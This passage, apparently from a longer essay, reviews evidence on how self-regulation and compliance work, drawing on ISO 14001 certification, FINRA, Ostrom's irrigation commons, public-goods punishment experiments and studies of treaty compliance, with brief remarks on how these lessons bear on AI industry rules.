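ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, has a better record. The International Organization for Standardization, a Geneva-based federation of national standards bodies, launched it in 1996. To be certified, a plant has to review its effect on the environment, draw up a plan, assign responsibility for carrying it out and have a way of correcting problems. A plant can declare that it meets the standard, but ISO strongly encourages it to hire outside auditors. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant.

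Potoski and Prakash asked whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. They studied 3,709 American plants, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001, and counted the months each plant was in violation of air pollution rules in 2000 and 2001. To correct for the selection effect, they estimated how likely each plant was to seek a certificate, given its past violations, inspections, size, emissions and surroundings, and adjusted the comparison accordingly.

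They estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The simple averages differed much less, with certified plants in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the correction, which assumes, among other things, that a plant's emissions affect its legal record only by changing how likely it is to seek a certificate. The result held up when they used other statistical models.

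Plants with mixed compliance records were more likely to join than those with the best or worst records. A plant that had been in violation about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of obtaining an ISO 14001 certificate, compared with about 1% for plants that had always or never been in violation. Plants with good records may have had little to gain from a better reputation, while the worst plants may have found the standard too expensive to meet. Plants that received more inspections were also more likely to join. The certificates seem to have impressed regulators more than shoppers. All nine officials whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed recognised ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment, but only one of three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers.

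Potoski and Prakash think outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, since ISO 14001 had no clear way of punishing members who fell short. The American Chemistry Council later provided a test of this idea when it began requiring outside certification, modelled on ISO 14001, in 2005. All members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

Two studies found that certification had no statistically significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants after the new requirement, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants.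 These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that Responsible Care had lacked more than an outside audit.

The auditors' task may explain the disappointing result. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, companies had to show that they had a management system and were making progress, but the certificate set no emissions level for plants to meet. Such an audit makes it harder to operate without a system, but not necessarily harder to pollute. By then, the programme also required little beyond what the law did. Government rules covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002.

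The findings on the two programmes may also differ because Potoski and Prakash measured violations of the law, which included failures to follow the procedures in a plant's permit. A good management system can prevent missed deadlines and faulty records without reducing pollution. The evidence on whether ISO 14001 also reduces emissions is mixed. Prakash and Potoski conclude in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 members pollute less on average, but the 2013 draft also cites work by King and others that found no link between certification and lower emissions.

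### Expelling members

Audits make cheating more likely to be caught, but they deter it only if firms that are caught lose something. If the institution expels those firms, they lose the benefits of membership, so making membership more valuable deters cheating as well as attracting members. Firms that never intended to comply also have less reason to apply.

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In at least one programme, dirtier firms were more likely to join, while in another, cleaner firms were. Only the programmes that had expelled members avoided attracting polluters. With only four programmes, some other difference between them could easily explain this pattern.

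Associations have reasons to avoid expelling members. They depend on members' fees, and they speak for the industry with more authority when most companies in it are members. American competition law also limits how far firms can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. And an expelled company can usually keep operating without the label, while the association loses whatever influence it had over the company.

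An outside authority can make the threat more serious, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for INPO by closing Peach Bottom. King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use the threat of government regulation or the power of outside groups to discipline members. He adds that they need clear and impartial checks, which third parties often carry out in the more successful programmes.

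### FINRA, where membership is compulsory

The AI industry plans to model a body of its own on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is much stricter than Responsible Care. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine or suspend its members, expel firms and bar individuals from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

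Compulsory membership changes both conditions. A brokerage firm can't do business with the public unless it belongs to FINRA, so membership is worth nearly as much as the business itself, and few firms would give it up to avoid the cost of compliance. Expulsion is also a far bigger loss than the removal of a label. This should deter cheating well if FINRA catches enough cheats and is willing to expel them.

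Misconduct is still common. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016; final version 2019) examined the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. The records came from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, and covered 1.2 million people, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the figure was more than 15%. Egan and colleagues put the median damages at $40,000.

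About a third of the advisers with records had offended more than once. Those with a past offence were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one, so a record is a useful warning. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, according to International Adviser. The firms that hired them tended to pay less and to have more misconduct among their existing staff.

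Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and serve customers who don't know how to check an adviser's record, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed customers. Misconduct was most common at firms that dealt with ordinary households, and in counties where people were older, richer and less educated. This division of customers helps explain how dishonest firms can survive beside honest ones for years, even though anyone can look up the records.

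The study shows that the power to expel is not enough to stop repeated misconduct. Losing a job is a much smaller sanction for advisers if another firm will soon hire them. Publishing their records adds little if the next firm's customers never look them up, so the main deterrent left is a suspension or a ban from the industry. The study doesn't show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because it doesn't compare FINRA's advisers with similar advisers who work without such a body.

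## Complying because others comply: monitoring, sanctions and a say in the rules

FINRA has investigators and can end a career, but no authority can watch everyone it governs. Most rules survive because most people keep them even when nobody is checking. For example, governments audit only a small share of tax returns, yet in many countries most people pay most of what they owe.

The political scientist Margaret Levi explained this behaviour in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) as "quasi-voluntary compliance". It is voluntary because people often pay taxes when nobody is forcing them to, but only partly, because the state punishes the evaders it catches. It is also a form of conditional compliance, since people follow the rule as long as enough others do and the authority keeps its commitments.

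### What a willing taxpayer has to believe

In Levi's account, taxpayers are willing to pay their share only if they believe that the government will deliver what it promised and that most other people are paying too. If the government never builds the roads it promised, their taxes are wasted, however many others pay. They care whether others pay because they don't want to be suckers who pay for everyone else.

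Enforcement supports this second belief. Earlier theorists treated conditional cooperation as an alternative to coercion, but Levi thought it depended on coercion. A prosecution frightens people who are thinking of cheating and reassures people who are willing to pay but fear that others aren't.

A few cheats can lead everyone else to stop complying, as an invented example shows. Suppose a town has 100 taxpayers. Ten pay only if forced, thirty pay as long as at least 95 people do, and sixty pay as long as at least 70 do. At first everyone expects everyone else to pay, so 90 people pay. The thirty see that this is below 95 and stop, which leaves 60. That is below 70, so the sixty stop too, and the town collects nothing. But if inspectors make six of the ten pay, 96 people pay and nobody else has a reason to stop.

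The government's conduct also affects compliance. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) recalls her research on military volunteers in the twentieth century, when English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers and French speakers resisted. French speakers felt the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they feared that officers would give orders only in English. They also thought the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. English speakers probably felt closer to Britain too, so broken promises may not explain the whole difference.

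### How farmers share water in Valencia

Taxpayers can rely on the state to catch cheats, but a group with no state behind it has to police itself, and each member would rather leave that work to the others. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied groups that had managed to police themselves despite this problem, some of them for centuries.

One of these groups farms the dry plain around the Spanish city of Valencia. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals met in a monastery to agree on written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how to divide it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals, how to choose officials and what fines to charge. When Ostrom wrote, farmers in the area had been meeting to revise such rules for at least 550 years.

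In an ordinary season, farmers take water in a fixed order, generally from the top of the canal to the bottom. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, farms whose crops most need water get priority.

Farmers are strongly tempted to cheat, since taking water out of turn can save a whole crop. But the rotation brings together the two people who care most about a breach. The next farmer in line waits nearby and will notice if the farmer using the water takes extra time, and the farmer using the water will notice if the next one starts early. Guards also patrol the canals. They answer to an elected official, the syndic, who has to farm land on the canal himself and can lose his job if he shares out the water unfairly.

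Disputes go to a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, which has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics of the canals are the judges, but a syndic steps aside if the case concerns his own canal. They hear cases without lawyers, in front of a crowd, and decide immediately.

Books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 farmers each had around 25 opportunities a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The books record about 200 cases of illegal taking a year, which is 0.8% of the opportunities. Guards surely missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, farmers passed up about 97% of their chances to steal.

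The fines were at most a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Ostrom thought this made sense because a farmer who steals once in a desperate week will probably keep the rules afterwards, and a harsh penalty could turn him against them. A small fine is enough to embarrass him and show him that his neighbours would probably not get away with stealing either. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appeared in the book only once. Ostrom expected communities to punish repeat offenders more heavily, because they threaten everyone else's willingness to comply.

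She also explained why people monitor one another. Guards in the Spanish systems kept part of the fines. A farmer who watches his neighbours also learns whether he can keep obeying the rules without being a sucker. Earlier theorists had overlooked this private benefit, so they treated monitoring as a pure sacrifice.

Groups can tolerate more breaches when each one does little damage. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the common forest, for example by cutting trees above the permitted size. Witnesses kept quiet because they knew their neighbours were desperate and thought the trouble would pass. The villagers still limited what they took, and the forest survived. In the village of Shiwa, a severe drought tempted farmers, and even the guards, to break the dykes and take water, which could have greatly harmed others. All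 the adult men therefore patrolled the dykes together every night until the emergency was over.

### Testing Ostrom's principles

Ostrom compared Valencia with other long-lasting systems in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines. Their detailed rules differed, but she found that they shared eight principles. She called the list "quite speculative", and she had chosen these systems because they had lasted.

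Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 77 cases, including failures, drawn from 91 later studies, mostly of forests, fisheries and irrigation. They split three of the principles in two, then recorded which principles each community followed and whether it had managed its resource successfully.

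| Principle | Successful cases that met it | Failed cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Somebody monitors users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
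| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government accepts users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Local bodies work within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The clearest difference between successes and failures is whether monitors answer to the people who use the resource. For example, in Nepal's Jylachitti forest, villagers hired, paid and supervised two guards. In the Dhulkhel forest, also in Nepal, local authorities paid the guards and villagers did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people in Dhulkhel were starting to take too much timber.

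These figures don't prove that the principles cause success. Many studies didn't mention every principle, so the comparison for accountable monitors rests on only 38 cases. Researchers who see a well-run fishery may also look harder for signs of good rules. Outcomes can also affect the rules. One study of 95 forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were in trouble.

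Some critics also doubt that close communities need penalties. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend time reaching agreement about water rather than punish one another. They shared labour, churches and savings clubs, which gave them other reasons to stay on good terms.

### Punishment in the laboratory

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because the researcher decides which groups can punish. The best-known one, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), put 112 students into anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens, chose how many to put into a common project, and kept the rest.

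Each token given to the project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the student who gave it got back only 0.4. Each student ended the round with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and with 20 if all four kept everything. But if one student kept everything while the other three gave everything, that student ended with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

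The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also punish. After seeing what each member had given, a student could assign punishment points to the others. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings in that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Nobody could build a reputation, because the computer hid which choices in different rounds came from the same student. A student who cared only about money would therefore never punish in the last round, and by the usual game-theory reasoning would not punish earlier either.

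Some students stayed in the same group and others joined a new one every round. The table shows how many of the 20 tokens they gave on average.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of students gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. In the last round without it, 53% of the same students gave nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended.

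Students punished the lowest contributors most. In the fixed groups, a student who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to the strong anger that free-riding provoked in those who had cooperated.

Without punishment, cooperation can decline even if few people are wholly selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found that many people are willing to contribute when others do, but want to give a little less. For example, if everyone gives four-fifths of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens in the first round falls to 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth.

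People may still refuse to join a group that can punish them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested this with 84 participants, who played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every participant chose between a community without sanctions and one where members could reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

Giberson notes in *Punish or Perish?* that many participants avoided the community with sanctions at first, but by the last round 93% had chosen it. Its members gave an average of 19.3 tokens out of 20, compared with 3.2 in the community without sanctions. Even after paying for punishments, they earned 51.4 tokens, compared with 41.9 in the other community.

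Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and those who chose them did not earn significantly more in either Oxford or Warsaw. The choice was also unusually easy, because participants could see how well both communities were doing and could switch every round at no cost.

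Punishment can also backfire. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public-goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only those who gave little, while in others they punished generous members just as much. In some groups this wiped out the gain in cooperation that punishment usually brings.

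*Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich tended to cooperate quickly, while many in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves. Herrmann and colleagues found more of this punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Their sixteen groups are too few to tell which differences between countries are responsible.

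The Spanish water courts may have avoided this problem by judging accusations under known rules. Castellón still had feuds, though they were extremely rare. In 1486 one farmer made five accusations of theft and faced thirteen, and most of these disputes were between members of two families.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In these experiments, each extra token does the same amount of good. Some dangers instead have a threshold, below which little happens and beyond which everyone suffers. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked groups of ten students to contribute enough to avoid such a disaster. The students could first propose a target and make pledges, but the pledges were not binding.

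Most groups avoided the disaster when the students knew that they needed 150 units, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. They still agreed on ambitious targets, but gave much less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about how severe the disaster would be reduced cooperation far less.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much where the threshold lies. Suppose each member loses 15 if the disaster happens, and each unit contributed costs the giver 1. If the threshold is 150 units and the others will give 145, the last member can avoid the loss of 15 by spending 5, which makes this an assurance problem.

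Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each additional unit contributed reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.15 to each member and 1.50 to the group of ten, but the unit costs its contributor 1, so the members now face a prisoner's dilemma.

Better science can therefore make an agreement easier to keep. In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered when they narrowed the range enough. But knowing more about the damage a disaster would cause does not make up for not knowing how close it is.

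### Does a say in the rules add anything?

Valencia's farmers made their own rules, but Ostrom was cautious about treating that as the reason they complied. She pointed out that it is easy to agree to a rule in advance and much harder to follow it when breaking it would save a crop. The original agreement also can't explain why later generations complied.

One of her own successful cases raises further doubt. In Alicante, also in eastern Spain, a farmer needed at least 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigators' general assembly, but 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. The system lasted even though many of the people it governed probably had no vote.

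Giving people a say in the rules can still help by making the rules better. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles in the common forest before the official opening day. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. The village fined them but let them pay with a donation to the school. If the headman had consulted them about the date, they might have had no reason to break the rule.

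Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether people follow the same rule more closely when they have voted for it. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperative partner, which would turn the game into an assurance problem. A computer randomly determined whether to count the votes or make the decision itself, and participants then learned which had happened.

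This allowed the researchers to compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine. These people cooperated more when their group had chosen the fine than when the computer had imposed it. Because the fine was the same, better rules can't explain the difference.

Part of the effect may come from members learning, when their group votes for a fine, that many of the others want to cooperate, which is useful to know in an assurance problem. If this is the main reason, a public promise by each member might work nearly as well as a vote. The experiment also involved small stakes and strangers, so it provides little evidence of how long the effect would last.

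Levi and John Ahlquist studied dockworkers' unions, some of whose members refused to load cargo in protest against Japan's invasion of Manchuria in the 1930s and apartheid in the 1980s, although they risked their pay, their jobs and even jail. They found that members were more likely to join such protests if their union let them vote directly on officers and contracts and debate what to do. Nearly everyone went along with the decision, including those who had disagreed. However, workers with strong political beliefs may be more likely both to build democratic unions and to make sacrifices for a cause.

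The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people can accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. They want authorities to listen to them, treat them with respect and apply the rules consistently. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate said they broke everyday laws, such as speed limits, less often. Respondents' views on legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than how likely they thought they were to get caught.

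Tyler later worked with Levi and Audrey Sacks on surveys from African countries. Their paper *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* linked fair and effective government to people's willingness to pay taxes. But they relied on what people told interviewers, because they had no measure of what people actually paid.

Levi has since proposed that legitimacy can remove the need for assurance that others will comply. In her account, people who think a government is both untrustworthy and illegitimate comply only under coercion. Those who think it is trustworthy comply if it makes free-riders comply too, and those who think it is both trustworthy and legitimate comply even without that assurance. If she is right, a legitimate authority could rely much less on policing, but she calls the difficulty of testing these conditions "overwhelming".

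Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, question whether fair treatment causes people to obey the law. They reviewed research on the police and found that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate and to break fewer laws. But this may be because people who already respect the law judge the police more kindly, or because the police are more polite to people who cause no trouble. They found no good evidence that changing how officers behave leads people to commit fewer offences.

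This criticism doesn't apply to the voting experiment, where people were chosen at random to get a say, so a vote can improve compliance in at least some settings. But the evidence that monitoring and punishment work is much stronger. All of Ostrom's long-lasting communities used both, even though their members shared norms and cared about their reputations.

### From villages to powerful firms and states

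A handful of firms or states can watch one another more easily than a thousand farmers can, if breaches are visible. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no family may send more cows to the summer pasture than it can feed through the winter. The village has to count the cows anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depends on how many it sends. A safety rule is easier to enforce if it covers something others can count this way. The nuclear operators who let rivals inspect their plants had few secrets to protect, but most firms keep their work secret.

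The communities Ostrom studied also had unusually good reasons to value their reputations. Families farmed the same land for generations and expected their children to do the same. They had broadly similar wealth and skills, and none could hope to gain control of the whole valley by cheating for a season. A firm that expects a temporary lead to give it control of a market has much less reason to care what its competitors will think of it in twenty years.

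Large firms and states are also harder to punish. A large state can leave a treaty and make it much weaker, whereas a farmer can't move his land to another canal, and the other farmers can manage without him. Lo Iacono and colleagues give the temporary American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement as an example of how fragile such institutions are. Other members may therefore ignore a breach by a powerful member that they would punish in a weaker one.

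Anger is also a less reliable motive for punishment in an organisation than in a student who has only a few tokens to spend. Managers may be furious with a rival that neglects safety, but they have to justify the cost of punishing it to their shareholders. A company could also use a complaints procedure to burden a more careful competitor, much as some participants punished the most generous members of their group.

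Valencia's small fines work because one stolen turn of water does limited harm. If five firms run dangerous plants, one that cheats is a fifth of the industry and may alone cause the disaster the rule exists to prevent. That situation is closer to the drought in Shiwa, where the village tried to prevent every breach instead of relying on small penalties afterwards. Preventing disaster is harder still when nobody knows how much restraint is enough, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

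Giving firms a say in the rules may make them more willing to comply, but it can also weaken the rules. A farmer who votes for a bad water rule risks his own crops. When firms write their own safety rules, much of the danger falls on people who have no vote, which is one reason people complain about who writes the rules for AI. Firms may then comply almost perfectly with rules that are too weak.

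## What treaty compliance shows, and what it hides

States have even more freedom than firms to write rules that are easy to keep. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and no world government forces them to honour it. A good compliance record may therefore mean that states take their promises seriously, or that they promised very little. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their catch quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Chayes and Chayes (1993) give this example in *On Compliance*, but they still think compliance is worth studying because treaties are usually designed to encourage behaviour that would reduce the problem they address.

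### Keeping promises, or promising little

Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers, argue that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials have limited time, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of working out whether breaking it would benefit their state. States also help write the treaties they sign. The American position on protecting the ozone layer, for example, had to satisfy the departments of State, Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several White House offices before talks began. And most officials believe they should obey the law, so a colleague who proposes breaking a treaty will struggle to persuade them.

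Chayes and Chayes think states seldom break treaties deliberately. Sometimes the wording is unclear. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory, and lawyers could argue either way about Soviet radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border. Some governments lack the staff or money to comply. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported how much they used, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Compliance can also take years when it requires large economic changes. Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer clearer rules, assistance and discussion to sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise. They compare treaties to speed limits, which remain useful even if the average driver goes ten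 miles an hour too fast.

They admit that nobody can prove the general claim with statistics. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is not obvious how to weigh that restraint against the two invasions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give the best-known reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that states generally comply well with treaties, but think this is mostly because the treaties are shallow, meaning that they require states to do little they would not have done anyway. As an analogy, they imagine a school official whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters. She counts the wrong notes at concerts there and in a rival district that kept its music budget, and finds about equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her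 own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Some of the evidence comes from arms control. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited American and Soviet missile launchers but allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. In trade, where the rules did become more demanding, enforcement also became stronger. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block any retaliation. Since the World Trade Organization replaced the GATT in 1995, retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

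Downs and colleagues also find plenty of deliberate cheating. Under the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War, Japan built the cruiser *Atago* 20% bigger than it had announced, which neither ambiguity in the treaty nor a lack of capacity to comply explains.

The deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the START treaty of 1991 cut the strategic warheads it covered by 40%. Neither treaty had provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have differed much from what would have happened anyway. They may be right, but their theory is hard to test because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

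### Counting who signs, and when

Responsible Care may have looked worse than it was because heavy polluters were more likely to join. The opposite selection effect can make a treaty look more effective than it is, if the states that sign are the ones that find compliance easy. Researchers have debated whether this happened with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s founding agreement. Members can choose whether to accept Article VIII, but acceptance is permanent. Those that accept promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, so an importer can always get the foreign currency to pay a supplier.

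In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She estimated that a country without the commitment had an 87% chance of restricting payments in a given year, compared with 69% for a country in the same economic position that had made it. The effect peaked at 27 percentage points about two years after a country had last restricted payments, and nearly disappeared after six years.

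The IMF did little to enforce the promise, and countries that borrowed from it were more likely to impose restrictions. Simmons thinks governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders. Countries with a strong rule of law complied more, but democracy by itself was not associated with greater compliance. Governments were also much more likely to break the promise if others in their region were breaking it. Simmons's explanation is that investors forgive a violation more easily when many countries commit it at once, although the pattern resembles conditional compliance.

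*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used the same data and reached a different conclusion. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for non-signatories. But much of the change came before signing. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before they did. The IMF normally encouraged governments to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign.

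Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. A government that believes in open markets is more likely to sign and also more likely to comply, and no dataset records that belief directly. She therefore used a statistical model that estimates how far such unmeasured factors affect both decisions. With this model, she estimated that signing made a country 13% less likely to reimpose restrictions in the first year after lifting them, and had almost no effect later.

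Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein had changed several things in the analysis at once. When they reran her model with and without the correction for selection, the correction lowered the first-year effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 percentage points. They also argued that her method was unreliable because one of its variables predicted almost perfectly which countries had signed. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they found effects close to Simmons's original ones. Governments may also have lifted restrictions early so that they could sign, in which case some of the improvement before the signature is an effect of the treaty too.

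The dispute is not settled, partly because comparing similar countries can't rule out unmeasured differences between them. But all of these estimates are far below the 50-point gap between the two groups' records, so judging Article VIII by how well its members behaved would greatly overestimate its effect.

Von Stein thinks the commitment can still be useful. If only governments that have already reformed can sign, a signature gives investors reliable information, which Responsible Care's label did not give the public. This is a modest achievement for a safety rule, since telling outsiders who is careful doesn't make anyone more careful.

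### Why deeper rules are harder to enforce

An invented example shows why Downs and colleagues expect deeper treaties to need more enforcement. Ten countries share a polluted sea. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Without a treaty, each country cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it would gain. Each country then receives 10 from the combined cuts and pays 0.5, for a net gain of 9.5.

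Suppose a treaty requires each country to cut *d* units. If all comply, each country's net benefit is 10*d* − *d*²/2. A country that secretly goes back to cutting 1 unit saves (*d*² − 1)/2 in costs but loses the *d* − 1 in benefits it got from its own extra cuts. Its net gain from cheating is (*d* − 1)²/2, which rises quickly as the required cuts get deeper.

| Cut required of each country | Yearly gain from the treaty, per country | Gain from cheating for one year | Chance of punishment needed to deter cheating |
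|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 5 | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| 10 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 100% |

In the last column, the other members punish a cheat by suspending the treaty for a year, so the cheat loses its own gain from it. A cut of 10 is best for the group, but members will comply only if cheats are certain to be caught and punished. A cut of 2 needs almost no enforcement, so decades of perfect compliance with it would be very little evidence that the same members would comply with a cut of 10.

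Downs and colleagues make the same point with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. The threat of raising tariffs again for two periods is enough to protect an agreement to cut them by 5%, but even the threat of raising them forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

The argument applies only where states are tempted to cheat, not where they only need a common rule, such as which side of a shipping lane to use. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if most important treaties just set common rules of this kind. Treaties that limit weapons, pollution or dangerous industries seem unlikely to fit that description.

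### Wide membership or deep rules

The example assumes that the others will suspend the treaty if one country cheats, but they may not want to. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an agreement if nobody could force them to. In his model, members choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group. If one country leaves, the remaining members choose again on the same basis.

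By this logic, the ideal treaty among the ten countries would not last. When all ten take part, each cuts 10 units and gets a net benefit of 50. If one leaves, the other nine reduce their cuts only slightly, to 9 units each, while the country that left cuts 1 unit and gets 81.5. The nine could threaten to abandon the treaty, but the threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would reduce each one's net benefit from 41.5 to 9.5.

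Countries keep leaving until three remain. Each of those three cuts 3 units and gets 11.5, and would get the same if it left. The seven outsiders get 15.5 each without doing anything extra. An agreement with three members is better than none, but it provides very little of the benefit that full cooperation would bring.

The number three depends on the costs and benefits assumed here. Barrett found more generally that many countries will stay in a self-enforcing agreement only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. Where cooperation would achieve a great deal, leaving is also very attractive, because a country that leaves still benefits from the large cuts that others make.

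Governments can try to keep everyone in by requiring less. If all ten countries agreed to cut just 2 units each, every country would get 18, which is more than any country gets when three have a deeper agreement. A country would gain only 0.5 by cheating, so mild embarrassment might be enough to deter it. A shallow treaty can therefore be worth having, although 18 is far less than the 50 each country would get from full cooperation.

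Chayes and Chayes recommend starting with easy obligations and tightening them as members gain experience. The ozone agreements followed this path. The 1985 Vienna Convention required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues suggest that states could instead start with a few committed members, who would set and enforce high standards.

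In Barrett's model, countries are identical and can respond to one that leaves a treaty only by polluting a little more themselves. Real governments have other ways to put pressure on each other, and some of the most successful treaties depend on them.

### Oil tankers

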